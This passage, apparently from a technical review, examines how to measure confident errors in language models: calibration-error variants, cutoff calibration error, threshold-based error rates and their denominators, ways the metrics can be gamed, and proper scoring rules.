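Counting only overconfident bins stops the measure from penalizing a cautious model, but an overconfident bin in the middle of the scale can still determine the result. Sparse bins near certainty also remain a problem. At a confidence of 0.95, a model can't be underconfident by more than 5 points, so any larger gap that arises by chance is in the overconfident direction, and the measure still counts it.

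Restricting the maximum to bins above 0.9 ensures that the gap it finds is at high confidence. With ten equal bins, however, only one bin is left, so the maximum is that bin's gap of 2.7 points. Finding the 9.5-point gap requires narrower bins with fewer answers in each. This is feasible for a model like GPT-6 Sol, which gave nearly all its answers in the medical test with confidence above 0.9, but much harder for Claude Opus 5.5, which rarely reported such high confidence on *EarthRecord*.

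Requiring a minimum number of answers per bin reduces noise. In a calibrated bin with 100 answers at 0.95, an overconfident gap of 5 points or more appears only about 3% of the time. But the measure then ignores errors in smaller bins. With a minimum of 500, the group at 0.995 drops out of the example evaluation and the MCE falls to 1 point. With a minimum of 100, a model could get all of its 99 most confident answers wrong without affecting the measure. It is safer to keep the small bins and report an exact binomial interval for each, so that readers can see how much of a gap could be due to chance.

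Multiplying each gap by the bin's share of the answers greatly reduces the influence of sparse bins. The University of Washington note defines the MCE this way, as a compromise between the worst case and practical importance, so "MCE" in a paper may mean either the weighted or the unweighted maximum. The note proves that the weighted maximum is never larger than the ECE, and that the ECE is never larger than the weighted maximum times the number of distinct confidence values. But weighting also reduces the influence of the tail. In the altered version, the underconfident answers at 0.55 score 1.10 points and the overconfident ones at 0.995 only 0.38.

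For high-confidence errors, a workable metric is the largest overconfident gap among the bins above 0.9, reported with its interval and the number of answers. The result still depends on where the analyst draws the bins. For example, merging the top two groups raises the weighted version from 0.38 to 0.54 points, because both groups are overconfident and their excess errors add up. Taking the maximum over every possible interval of confidence removes the need to choose bins.

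### The maximum over intervals

Rossellini and colleagues proposed this measure in 2025 under the name cutoff calibration error. They point out that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a risk of 73% from one of 74%, but does need to know whether a patient is above the cutoff for treatment. Their definition, written for a model's confidence in its answers, is

max over all intervals I of |E[(Y − c) × 1{c is in I}]|,

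where c is the confidence, Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last factor is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it. For each interval, the formula gives the size of the calibration gap multiplied by the interval's share of all answers.

In a test, the calculation counts excess errors, which are the actual errors minus the number implied by the stated confidences. The table gives the excess errors for the example evaluation and a running total of Y − c, starting from the lowest confidence.

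| Confidence | Excess errors | Running total of Y − c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −10 | +10 |
| 0.65 | 0 | +10 |
| 0.75 | −25 | +35 |
| 0.85 | 0 | +35 |
| 0.95 | +16 | +19 |
| 0.995 | +38 | −19 |

The interval with the largest total contains the answers at 0.95 and 0.995, which have 16 + 38 = 54 excess errors. The largest total on the underconfident side is 35, so the cutoff calibration error is 54 / 10,000 = 0.0054.

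The measure considers every interval, so it can find errors that fixed bins miss. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) applies the same maximum to the confidence of a classifier's top answer. In its example, the error measured with three equal bins is zero, but the maximum over intervals is at least 0.2.

The running total is the basis of an older family of statistics. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, at Meta, sort the n answers by confidence and compute

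C_k = (1/n) × Σ (Y_j − c_j), summed over the k least confident answers.

The total over any interval is the difference between two values of C_k, so the largest total over all intervals is the highest value minus the lowest, counting the starting value of zero. This range is the Kuiper statistic, from 1962, and equals the cutoff calibration error measured on the sample. For the example evaluation, it is (35 + 19) / 10,000 = 0.0054.

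The related Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest distance of C_k from zero. Here it is 0.0035, which comes from the underconfident answers at 0.75 and below. If the running total starts from the highest confidence instead, the largest distance is 0.0054. This second version is the maximum, over all thresholds, of the gap among the answers above the threshold multiplied by their share of the test. The range of the running total is the same whichever end it starts from.

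Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also recommend plotting C_k against the share of answers included so far. The slope between any two points is the accuracy minus the mean confidence for the answers between them. In the example evaluation, the line falls from +0.0019 to −0.0019 over the last 4% of answers, a slope of −0.095, so the 9.5-point gap appears as a steep drop at the right-hand edge. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues used the same kind of plot on 1.28 million ImageNet training images and saw that the predictions with a probability of at least 0.97, a third of the total, were well calibrated. They found this much harder to see in the reliability diagrams.

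### What a small cutoff error guarantees near certainty

If the cutoff calibration error is δ, the gap in any interval is at most δ divided by the interval's share of the answers. In the example evaluation, the answers above 0.99 are 4% of the test, so their gap is at most 0.0054 / 0.04 = 0.135, or 13.5 points. This limit is tighter than the 22 points the ECE allows, but it is still weak, because answers with a mean confidence of 99.5% could be only 86% accurate. If only 1% of the answers were above 0.99, the limit would be 54 points, and with 0.5% it would exceed 100 points and rule nothing out. The cutoff error avoids the choice of bins, but like the ECE it multiplies each gap by a share of the answers, so it can still be small when a small tail has a large gap.

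Its main advantage over the ECE is that a finite test can estimate it. Rossellini and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a low ECE for every possible distribution of data unless the model's confidences are mostly limited to a finite set of values. For the cutoff error, they prove that the estimate from n answers is within

(20 + √(2 log(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the accepted risk of failure). With 10,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.22, about 40 times the value in the example evaluation. The constant of 20 comes from a proof that has to cover every case, and the errors in practice are much smaller.

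*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with 1,000 samples in which the estimated cutoff error had a standard deviation between 0.012 and 0.016. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it should be roughly 0.004 to 0.005 for 10,000 answers.

One of these simulations also shows that fixed bins can badly underestimate calibration error. The true probabilities followed a symmetric U-shaped curve, which the model, a logistic regression, can't represent. The model should therefore give nearly the same prediction every time, and most predictions should fall in the same one or two bins. The average cutoff error was 0.136, and the average ECE with ten bins was 0.064. The true ECE is never smaller than the cutoff error, so the ten-bin estimate must have been less than half the true ECE on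 average.

A spread of 0.004 is still nearly as large as the 0.0054 in the example evaluation. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give a formula for the value to expect from a perfectly calibrated model, which is about 1.60σ in large samples, where

σ = √(Σ c_j(1 − c_j)) / n.

For the confidences in the example evaluation, the sum is 1,518, σ is 0.0039 and the expected value is 0.0062. (The formula assumes that all the confidences are different, so the expected value is somewhat lower with only six distinct values.) A cutoff error of 0.0054 is therefore not a clear sign of miscalibration, even though chance can't plausibly explain 40 errors in a group where a calibrated model would make 2.

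The measure misses this because most of the noise comes from the middle of the scale. The 400 answers at 0.995 contribute only 2 of the 1,518 in the sum. If an analyst decides before the test to look only at answers above 0.99, the standard deviation of the number of errors under perfect calibration is about 1.4, and the model's 38 excess errors are obvious. The maximum over all intervals is useful when nobody knows where the problem might be, but for high-confidence errors the relevant interval is known in advance, so searching the others only adds noise.

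### Guarantees for decisions

The previous section gave a guarantee based on the ECE for users who accept every answer at or above a threshold t (and lose t by accepting a wrong answer or 1 − t by rejecting a right one). Rossellini and colleagues prove a similar one for the cutoff error. The user's average loss is at most twice the cutoff error above that of the best monotone rule, meaning the best rule that never accepts an answer while rejecting a more confident one. (Rossellini and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.)

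For the example evaluation, the guarantee is 2 × 0.0054 = 0.0108. A user with a threshold of 0.99 accepts the 400 answers at 0.995 and loses 0.0036 more per question than one who accepts nothing, well within the guarantee. The ECE gives a slightly better guarantee here, 0.0089, and it covers rules that aren't monotone. But we know the ECE only because the model uses just six confidence values. For most models, we can reliably estimate the cutoff error but not the ECE.

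The restriction to monotone rules matters when the most confident answers are less reliable than those below them. In the example evaluation, answers at 0.95 are right 94% of the time and answers at 0.995 only 90% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.92 would do best to accept the answers at 0.95 and reject those at 0.995, which no monotone rule can do. The best monotone rule accepts both groups, as the user already does, so the user loses nothing relative to monotone rules but loses 0.0008 per question relative to the best rule of any kind.

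That loss is small, but Bairaktari and colleagues show that the cutoff error can miss much larger ones. They construct a model whose predictions are alternately too high and too low at neighbouring values. Suppose it uses ten values between 1/3 and 2/3, each for 0.3% of its predictions and with a gap of 1/3, and is perfectly calibrated everywhere else. Neighbouring gaps cancel in any interval that contains both, so the largest total comes from a single value and the cutoff error is 0.003 × 1/3 = 0.001. The ECE adds up all ten gaps without cancellation and is 0.01.

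The difference grows with more values. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, however a user acts on the predictions, some models with cutoff error ε cause a loss on the order of ε^(2/3), which is much larger than ε when ε is small. ChatGPT Pro found the proof and the exponent, and the researchers checked them.

They observed the same weakness in a simulation. When they replaced each prediction p with 1 − p, so that the most confident predictions were the worst, the cutoff error no longer tracked the users' losses. It remained an upper limit on them, but models with similar losses had very different cutoff errors.

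An alternative, the soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), covers every decision rule. It rounds each prediction at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m and measures how much a user could lose by trusting the rounded values. Here m is a power of two, chosen to balance this loss against the rounding error of 1/m. A user who rounds predictions in the same way loses at most four times the SCDL, for any payoffs between 0 and 1. The SCDL's estimation error shrinks almost as fast as that of the cutoff error.

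The rounding makes the SCDL poorly suited to answers close to certainty. A value of 0.01 corresponds to m = 128, or steps of about 0.8 percentage points. Confidences of 0.995 and 0.999 then each become either 0.992 or 1, although the first implies an error rate five times as high.

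## Error rates above a fixed confidence threshold

Someone who mainly cares about confident errors can fix a confidence threshold in advance and count the wrong answers above it. Many people use confidence in a similar way. A clinic, for example, might accept every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or higher and check the rest. But researchers differ in what they divide the count by, and they often give the resulting rates similar names.

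### Four rates from one count

Let N be the number of answers in the test and W the number of wrong ones. For a threshold τ, let n_τ be the number of answers with confidence of at least τ, and W_τ the number of those that are wrong. The coverage is n_τ / N. In the example evaluation, coverage is 20% at τ = 0.9 and 4% at τ = 0.99.

| Measure | Formula | At 0.9 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional error rate | W_τ / n_τ | 136 / 2,000 = 6.8% | 40 / 400 = 10% |
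| Joint high-confidence error rate | W_τ / N | 136 / 10,000 = 1.36% | 40 / 10,000 = 0.40% |
| Share of errors that are confident | W_τ / W | 136 / 2,151 = 6.3% | 40 / 2,151 = 1.9% |
| Ratio of actual to promised error | W_τ / Σ(1 − c) | 136 / 82 = 1.7 | 40 / 2 = 20 |

The sum in the last row is taken over the answers above the threshold. It gives a promised error of 4.1% at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.5% at 0.99.

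The conditional rate is the error rate for a user who accepts every answer above the threshold. The joint rate is more useful for predicting total damage, because multiplying it by the number of questions gives the number of confident errors. The share of errors that are confident is the fraction of all errors that get through if people check only the answers below the threshold. Of these measures, only the ratio tests calibration, because it compares the errors with what the model's confidence implies.

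The joint rate equals the conditional rate times the coverage. Raising the threshold can never increase the joint rate, since it can only remove errors from the count, but it can increase the conditional rate. In the example evaluation, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the conditional rate from 6.8% to 10% and reduces the joint rate from 1.36% to 0.40%.

The first section left open whether Jev was overconfident in the medical test, where it made 15 errors in 877 answers at 0.90 confidence or higher. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* gives the mean confidence of those answers as 0.982, which implies about 16 errors. The ratio of actual to implied errors is 0.95, so Jev's error rate almost exactly matched its confidence. Solar Decide's mean confidence was nearly the same, at 0.979, which implies about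 21 errors in 1,017 answers, but it made 110, a ratio of 5.1.

The ratio stops working when a model reports a confidence of exactly 1, because the promised error is then zero and a single mistake makes the ratio infinite. This happens in practice. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev to judge other models' answers. It gave 2,332 of its 4,850 verdicts a confidence of 1, and 2.2% of those were wrong according to the tests' labels. (A human check found many faulty labels in one of the three test sets, so the true rate is probably lower.)

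### Similar names, different denominators

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models on KalshiBench, a set of prediction-market questions, and reported an "overconfidence rate". This is a conditional rate, the share of answers above the confidence threshold that were wrong. The "High-Confidence Error Rate" in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* is a joint rate, the share of all cases that were both wrong and above the threshold. Meta AI's rate of 31.7% comes from 19 confident errors in 60 cases. Its conditional rate would be the same if it had given every case a confidence of at least 9 out of 10, and higher otherwise. Those 19 were its only errors, so 100% of its errors were confident.

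Nel's paper also includes a table of reliability by bin that appears to give conditional error rates. The table implies that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 66.3% of its answers with confidence between 90% and 100%, whereas the overconfidence rate shows it was wrong on 27.7% of those above 90%. But the table's accuracies for GPT-5.2 average about 40%, which is the share of questions that resolved "yes", while the model got 65.3% of questions right. The overconfidence rate is more believable because the table seems to treat every reported confidence as the probability of "yes", even when GPT-5.2 was expressing confidence in a "no".

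Some joint rates count only certain kinds of error. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions and reported "dangerous overconfidence", the share of all questions on which the model chose a clinically risky wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.80. This share fell from 8.0% to 1.6% when the models received a clinician's notes supporting the right answer. Nearly all of the drop came from the models making fewer risky errors, which fell from 12.0% to 2.6% of questions. The share of risky errors made with high confidence fell only from about 67% to about 62%.

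The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the better of two responses, Li and colleagues compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a confidence threshold of 0.9. Jev was wrong on 9 of its 138 confident verdicts (6.5%), compared with 2.0% for GPT-6. But confident errors made up 12% of all Jev's errors and 25% of GPT-6's. The comparison reverses because Jev was less accurate overall. It made about 75 errors on the 350 pairs, most of them at low confidence, while GPT-6 made about 24.

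Li and colleagues conclude that Jev is not unusually prone to confident errors, which is true when they are measured as a share of all its errors. But GPT-6 is the better choice for someone who plans to accept every JudgeBench verdict at 0.9 confidence or higher. Its percentages imply 6 errors in about 300 such verdicts, compared with 9 in 138 for Jev. The share of errors made with high confidence is more relevant to the system Li and colleagues were building, which sends Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6, because it shows what fraction of Jev's mistakes would not be sent.

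### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs L, and that a review costs r and always finds the error. If an answer has a probability e of being wrong, accepting it costs e × L on average, while reviewing it costs r. Accepting is cheaper when

e < r / L.

For a calibrated model, the error probability e is one minus the confidence, so the best threshold is 1 − r/L, where r is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. The threshold is 0.9 if an error costs 10 times as much as a review, and 0.99 if it costs 100 times as much.

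*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the same rule and compares the user's losses with those of someone who knows in advance which answers are wrong. An unnecessary review adds r to the user's loss, and accepting a wrong answer adds L − r, since the informed person would still lose r by reviewing it. If L is 1 and the threshold is t, these differences are 1 − t and t, the same losses used for the decision guarantees in the previous two sections.

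A cost ratio of 100 gives the payoffs from the earlier example, in which a user lost 3,600 units by trusting the 400 answers at 0.995. If an error costs only 10 times as much as a review, a user of the same model accepts all 2,000 answers at 0.9 or higher. The 136 errors cost as much as 1,360 reviews, so the user saves the cost of 640 reviews. All of that saving comes from the answers at 0.95, because the 40 errors among the answers at 0.995 cost as much as reviewing that whole group. The conditional rate of 6.8% is well below the limit of 10%, but it is an average, so it doesn't show that every group above the threshold is worth accepting.

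Reviewers make mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes that a share h of answers is still wrong after review. Reviewing then costs r + h × L on average, and it is cheaper than accepting only when the probability that the answer is correct is below

1 − h − r / L.

If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, a perfect reviewer should check every answer with confidence below 0.99. If 2% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the threshold falls to 0.97, because reviewing answers above that level costs more than it saves. If the formula gives a threshold of zero or less, no answer is worth reviewing. The paper concludes that no single threshold suits every field on a form, because the cost of an error and the skill of the reviewer both vary.

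The threshold can also depend on the model's answer. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), which deals with environmental monitoring, a wrong "yes" is a false alarm and a wrong "no" is a missed event, so each has its own cost and threshold. If a missed event costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm costs 10 times as much, the user should accept a "no" only at confidence above 0.99 and a "yes" only above 0.9. When staff can review only a fixed number of cases, the best policy is to review those with the largest expected saving. Both the thresholds and the review policy assume that the model's probabilities are accurate, as the paper states.

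### Many thresholds instead of one

Users with different costs need different thresholds, so a paper that reports the error rate at only one of them is of limited use to the others. A curve lets each user look up the relevant value. It also shows how the errors are spread over the confidence scale, as in these figures for the example evaluation:

| Threshold | Coverage | Conditional error rate | Promised error | Ratio |
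|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 90% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 15.8% | 15.4% | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 11.7% | 10.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 10.0% | 0.5% | 20 |

The error rate falls steadily up to a threshold of 0.9 and then rises. If confidence ranked the answers well, raising the threshold would keep lowering the error rate. The rise means that the most confident answers are less reliable than those just below them. Seeing this requires comparing rows of the table.

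Researchers who study selective prediction, where a model answers only when it is confident enough, plot the conditional error rate against coverage. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, call this the risk–coverage curve and train language models to reduce the area under it. To compute the area, they sort the N answers from most to least confident, calculate the error rate for the first answer, the first two, and so on up to all N, and average these N rates.

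A confident error counts towards nearly all of these rates, so it adds more to the area than an unconfident one. With 10,000 answers, an error on the most confident answer adds about 14 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. But the area depends only on the order of the answers. If a model replaced every confidence c with 1 − (1 − c)/10, so that 0.9 became 0.99, the error rate implied by its confidence would fall tenfold and the area wouldn't change. Luo and colleagues state that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking. A curve for detecting overconfidence should therefore have the threshold on its horizontal axis and show the implied error rate as a second line.

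The high-confidence end of either curve is also the noisiest. If the single most confident answer is wrong, the risk–coverage curve starts at 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes plotting the joint rate instead, which it calls "generalized risk". Each error then raises the curve by 1/N, wherever it falls in the ranking. This makes the curve smoother, but the curve never falls as coverage grows, so unreliable answers at the top of the scale are harder to notice.

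### Capping, and why coverage matters

Suppose the developers of the model in the example evaluation cap its confidence at 0.89. The model then makes no errors above 0.9, so the joint rate and the share of confident errors are both zero. The conditional rate and the ratio are undefined, because both divide zero by zero. The model still gives the same wrong answers, but its coverage at 0.9 drops from 20% to zero, which reveals the cap.

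*Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes the same trick in weather forecasting. An agency has a cheap automated system and an expensive one, and will keep the expensive one only if it does better in heavy rain. If the agency compares them only when the automated system forecasts at least 20 mm, that system's developers can cap its forecasts at 19.9 mm. The agency then has no cases to compare, so it shuts down the expensive system.

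A cautious model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. The table compares three decision models from *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* at a threshold of 0.90.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Coverage | Conditional error rate | Joint rate | Share of errors that are confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 77.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
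| Jev | 88.3% | 68.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 decision models in the test, but it has the lowest joint rate and the lowest share of confident errors here because its confidence rarely exceeds the threshold. Its conditional rate is close to that of Luna Decisions, which exceeds the threshold on five times as many questions.

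Letting a model decline to answer also lowers the joint rate. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8 on 21.1% of the questions. When it could abstain, this fell to 2.8%, but it answered only 42.7% of them. Among the answers it gave, 6.6% were confident errors. The rate of confident errors per answer therefore fell by a factor of about three, while the joint rate fell by a factor of seven or eight. Abstaining also halved the number of correct answers, from 63.9% of all questions to 31.8%.

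One way to prevent capping is to fix the coverage instead of the threshold, for example by comparing every model on its most confident 20% of answers. The capped model would then have the same 6.8% error rate as the original. But this comparison ignores the stated confidence, so it can't show whether the model is overconfident.

Adding easy questions to a test can lower a model's error rate above the threshold, and reporting coverage doesn't prevent this. If we add 2,000 questions to the example evaluation and the model answers them all correctly with 0.995 confidence, its coverage above 0.99 rises from 4% to 20%. Its conditional error rate falls from 10% to 1.7%, and the ratio of its actual error to the error implied by its confidence falls from 20 to 3.3, even though it still makes the same 40 confident errors on the original questions.

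### Where exactly the threshold lies

An analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the results can make the same model look good or bad. In the example evaluation, the model makes 20 times as many errors as its confidence implies at a threshold of 0.99, but only 1.1 times as many at 0.8, so a critic would choose the first and its developers the second. In a small test, moving the threshold slightly can be enough to change the impression. If the fifth most confident answer is the only error among the top five, the error rate is 20% with a threshold just below that answer's confidence and zero with one just above it.

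The same problem affects developers who search in good faith for a threshold that meets a target. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) promised users a certain accuracy among accepted answers and chose thresholds by their measured accuracy. In 147 of 190 evaluations, accuracy fell below the promised level. The medical benchmark of decision models avoids this problem by fixing the cutoff at 0.90, regardless of the test results.

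A threshold fixed in advance can still be ambiguous about whether it includes answers exactly at the threshold. This matters because language models that state their confidence favour a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that two of Meta's LLaMA-4 models reported exactly 90 for 35.6% and 38.9% of their answers. For these models, "above 90%" and "at least 90%" select very different groups of answers. Nel's formula uses "above 90%", but the accompanying text uses "at least 90%".

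If the model in the example evaluation had reported 0.90 confidence for the 3,000 answers it gave at 0.85, "above 0.9" would select 2,000 answers with an error rate of 6.8%, and "at least 0.9" would select 5,000 with an error rate of 11.7%.

Moving the threshold has almost no effect unless it crosses a round number. GPT-5.2 reported exactly 95 for 42.1% of its answers in Dai and Wang's tests, so thresholds of 0.94 and 0.95 would select nearly the same answers, but raising the threshold to 0.96 would remove that 42.1%. A coarser scale makes the jumps larger. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B rated its confidence from 0 to 9, and most of the ratings were 8 or 9. A rating of 8 becomes 0.889 when divided by 9, so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude every answer rated 8.

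Decision models return finer probabilities, but these can change from run to run. Jev's confidence in its chosen answer changed by about 0.014 on average between repeats of the same medical benchmark question. If an answer gets 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, a clinic with a threshold of 0.90 would review the answer after the first run but accept it after the second.

### Selecting by confidence and selecting by outcome

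All the rates so far are calculated over answers selected by confidence. Only the share of errors that are confident is calculated over the wrong answers, as the fraction that had high confidence. This difference determines whether calibration gives us a value to compare the result with.

If a model is calibrated, any group of answers selected by confidence alone should have an error rate equal to one minus the group's average confidence. This does not hold for answers selected because they were wrong. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it will rain on about ten of them. In a sample of only those ten days, the forecaster was 90% confident of dry weather and wrong every time.

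Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that selecting by outcome can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. They simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The "extremist" knew it too, but always added 2.5. (The observations had a standard deviation of 1, so this is a huge exaggeration.)

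| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all observations | Mean squared error, observations above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of observations. The perfect forecaster can't predict the noise, so its forecasts are usually too low when the result is extremely high. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. Always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if people judge forecasts only after a disaster.

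They add that selecting by the value of the forecast causes no problem, because calibration still determines what outcomes to expect. Taggart's example of the 19.9 mm forecasts doesn't contradict this. Selecting by confidence is a sound way to test whether confident answers are as reliable as their stated confidence implies, but it isn't enough to rank models that can affect which of their answers are included.

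Many papers nevertheless report the mean confidence on wrong answers. Nel found values between 69% and 80% for five models and took them as a sign of poor awareness of uncertainty. But a calibrated model is also fairly confident when it is wrong. If its confidence has mean m and variance v, its expected mean confidence on wrong answers is

m − v / (1 − m).

For the confidences in the example evaluation, m is 0.787 and v is 0.016, so a calibrated model's mean confidence on its wrong answers would be 71.2%. The actual model's is 71.9%. The difference of 0.7 points barely reflects the errors at 0.995, where the model makes 20 times as many as its confidence implies, because those 40 errors are less than 2% of the total. On yes-or-no questions, where the chosen answer should always have a confidence of at least 50%, a calibrated model's mean confidence on its wrong answers can't be below 50%.

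A model can also lower its mean confidence on wrong answers without getting better at distinguishing them from right ones. If the model in the example evaluation lowered all its confidences by 20 points, this mean would fall from 71.9% to 51.9%, while its ECE would rise from 0.9 to 19.8 points.

Comparing confidence on wrong and right answers removes this loophole, since lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Without outside evidence, the models in Wind and colleagues' radiology test had a mean confidence of 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. This 7-point difference suggests confidence would be a poor way to find the dangerous answers. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer, and they say it shouldn't be read as a probability of being correct, so the result isn't evidence of overconfidence.

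## Scores that penalise confident mistakes more heavily

A count of errors above a threshold treats a wrong answer at 0.91 confidence the same as one at 0.999. A score instead gives every answer a penalty that depends on its confidence and averages the penalties over the whole test, without using bins. For high-confidence errors, the important property of a score is how fast the penalty grows as confidence approaches 1.

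### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Some penalties encourage exaggeration. Suppose an answer's penalty is the distance between its confidence and the outcome, so 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure would expect a penalty of 0.18 if it reported 0.9, but only 0.10 if it reported 1. A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because its expected value is best when the reported confidence is the true belief. The two most common ones are:

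- the Brier score, with a penalty of (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one;
- the logarithmic score, with a penalty of −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

If the true probability of being right is p, the expected Brier penalty for reporting c is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the penalty is smallest when c = p. For the log score, reporting c instead of p adds p ln(p/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − c)) to the expected penalty. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when c = p and positive otherwise.

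The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. These are the penalties for one wrong answer:

| Confidence | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so it hardly distinguishes a mistake at 0.99 confidence from one at 0.999. The log penalty for a mistake has no upper limit and rises by 2.3 each time the stated chance of error falls tenfold.

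The log score, unlike the Brier score, also penalises the same amount of overconfidence more heavily at high confidence. If stated confidence is 5 percentage points too high, the expected Brier penalty increases by 0.0025 at any confidence level. The expected log penalty increases by 0.005 when stated confidence is 0.55 and by 0.059 when it is 0.99, almost 12 times as much.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, use a standard result that splits the average penalty of any proper score into two parts. One is the calibration loss, which comes from the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The other is the penalty that would remain if every confidence were corrected to match its accuracy. For the Brier score, the calibration loss is the average squared gap, and for the log score it is the average divergence given above. In the example evaluation, the 4% of answers at 0.995 account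 for very different shares of each measure:

| Measure | Whole test | From the answers at 0.995 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0089 | 0.0038 | 43% |
| Brier calibration loss | 0.00041 | 0.00036 | 88% |
| Log calibration loss | 0.0086 | 0.0084 | 97% |

These shares apply only to the calibration loss, which makes up 0.3% of the model's full Brier score of 0.156 and 1.8% of its full log score of 0.488. Comparing two models' full scores therefore mostly shows which one answers more questions correctly, or is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reporting only the full score can hide a serious calibration problem near certainty.

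Estimating the calibration loss is easy here because the model uses only six confidence values. For other models, Berta and colleagues fit a correction to the confidences on part of the test and measure how much it improves the score on the rest. On average, this can't overstate the calibration loss, but it can understate it substantially. In tests on two-class problems where they knew the true values, their method typically recovered 84% of the average absolute gap but only 37% of the average squared gap. The squared gap is harder to recover because the correction has to move each confidence by the right amount, not just in the right direction.

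### A penalty that depends on a threshold

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose a simpler score. They argue that language models keep making plausible false statements partly because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. They repeat the case against accuracy-only tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

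Their alternative states a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

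Here is how the model in the example evaluation would score if it answered whenever its confidence was above t:

| t | Penalty | Answers given | Score | Score if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 | +5,698 | +5,736 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5,000 | +2,070 | +2,340 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2,000 | +640 | +1,180 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 400 | −3,600 | +200 |

At t = 0.9, the model gets 1,864 answers right and 136 wrong, so it scores 1,864 − 9 × 136 = +640. At t = 0.99, the payoffs are the same as for the earlier user who trusted the 400 answers at 0.995, and the model also loses 3,600 points.

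The last two columns differ by the number of excess errors times 1/(1 − t), because each excess error turns a gain of 1 into a loss of t/(1 − t). The 54 excess errors above 0.9 therefore lower the score by 540 points at t = 0.9, and the 38 above 0.99 lower it by 3,800 at t = 0.99.

The table applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence. If the model itself decides whether to answer, the test instead measures whether it follows the scoring rule in its instructions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained with the threshold in the prompt made much the same decisions whatever the threshold was. In another experiment, an instruction to abstain affected how often models abstained more than the size of the penalty did.

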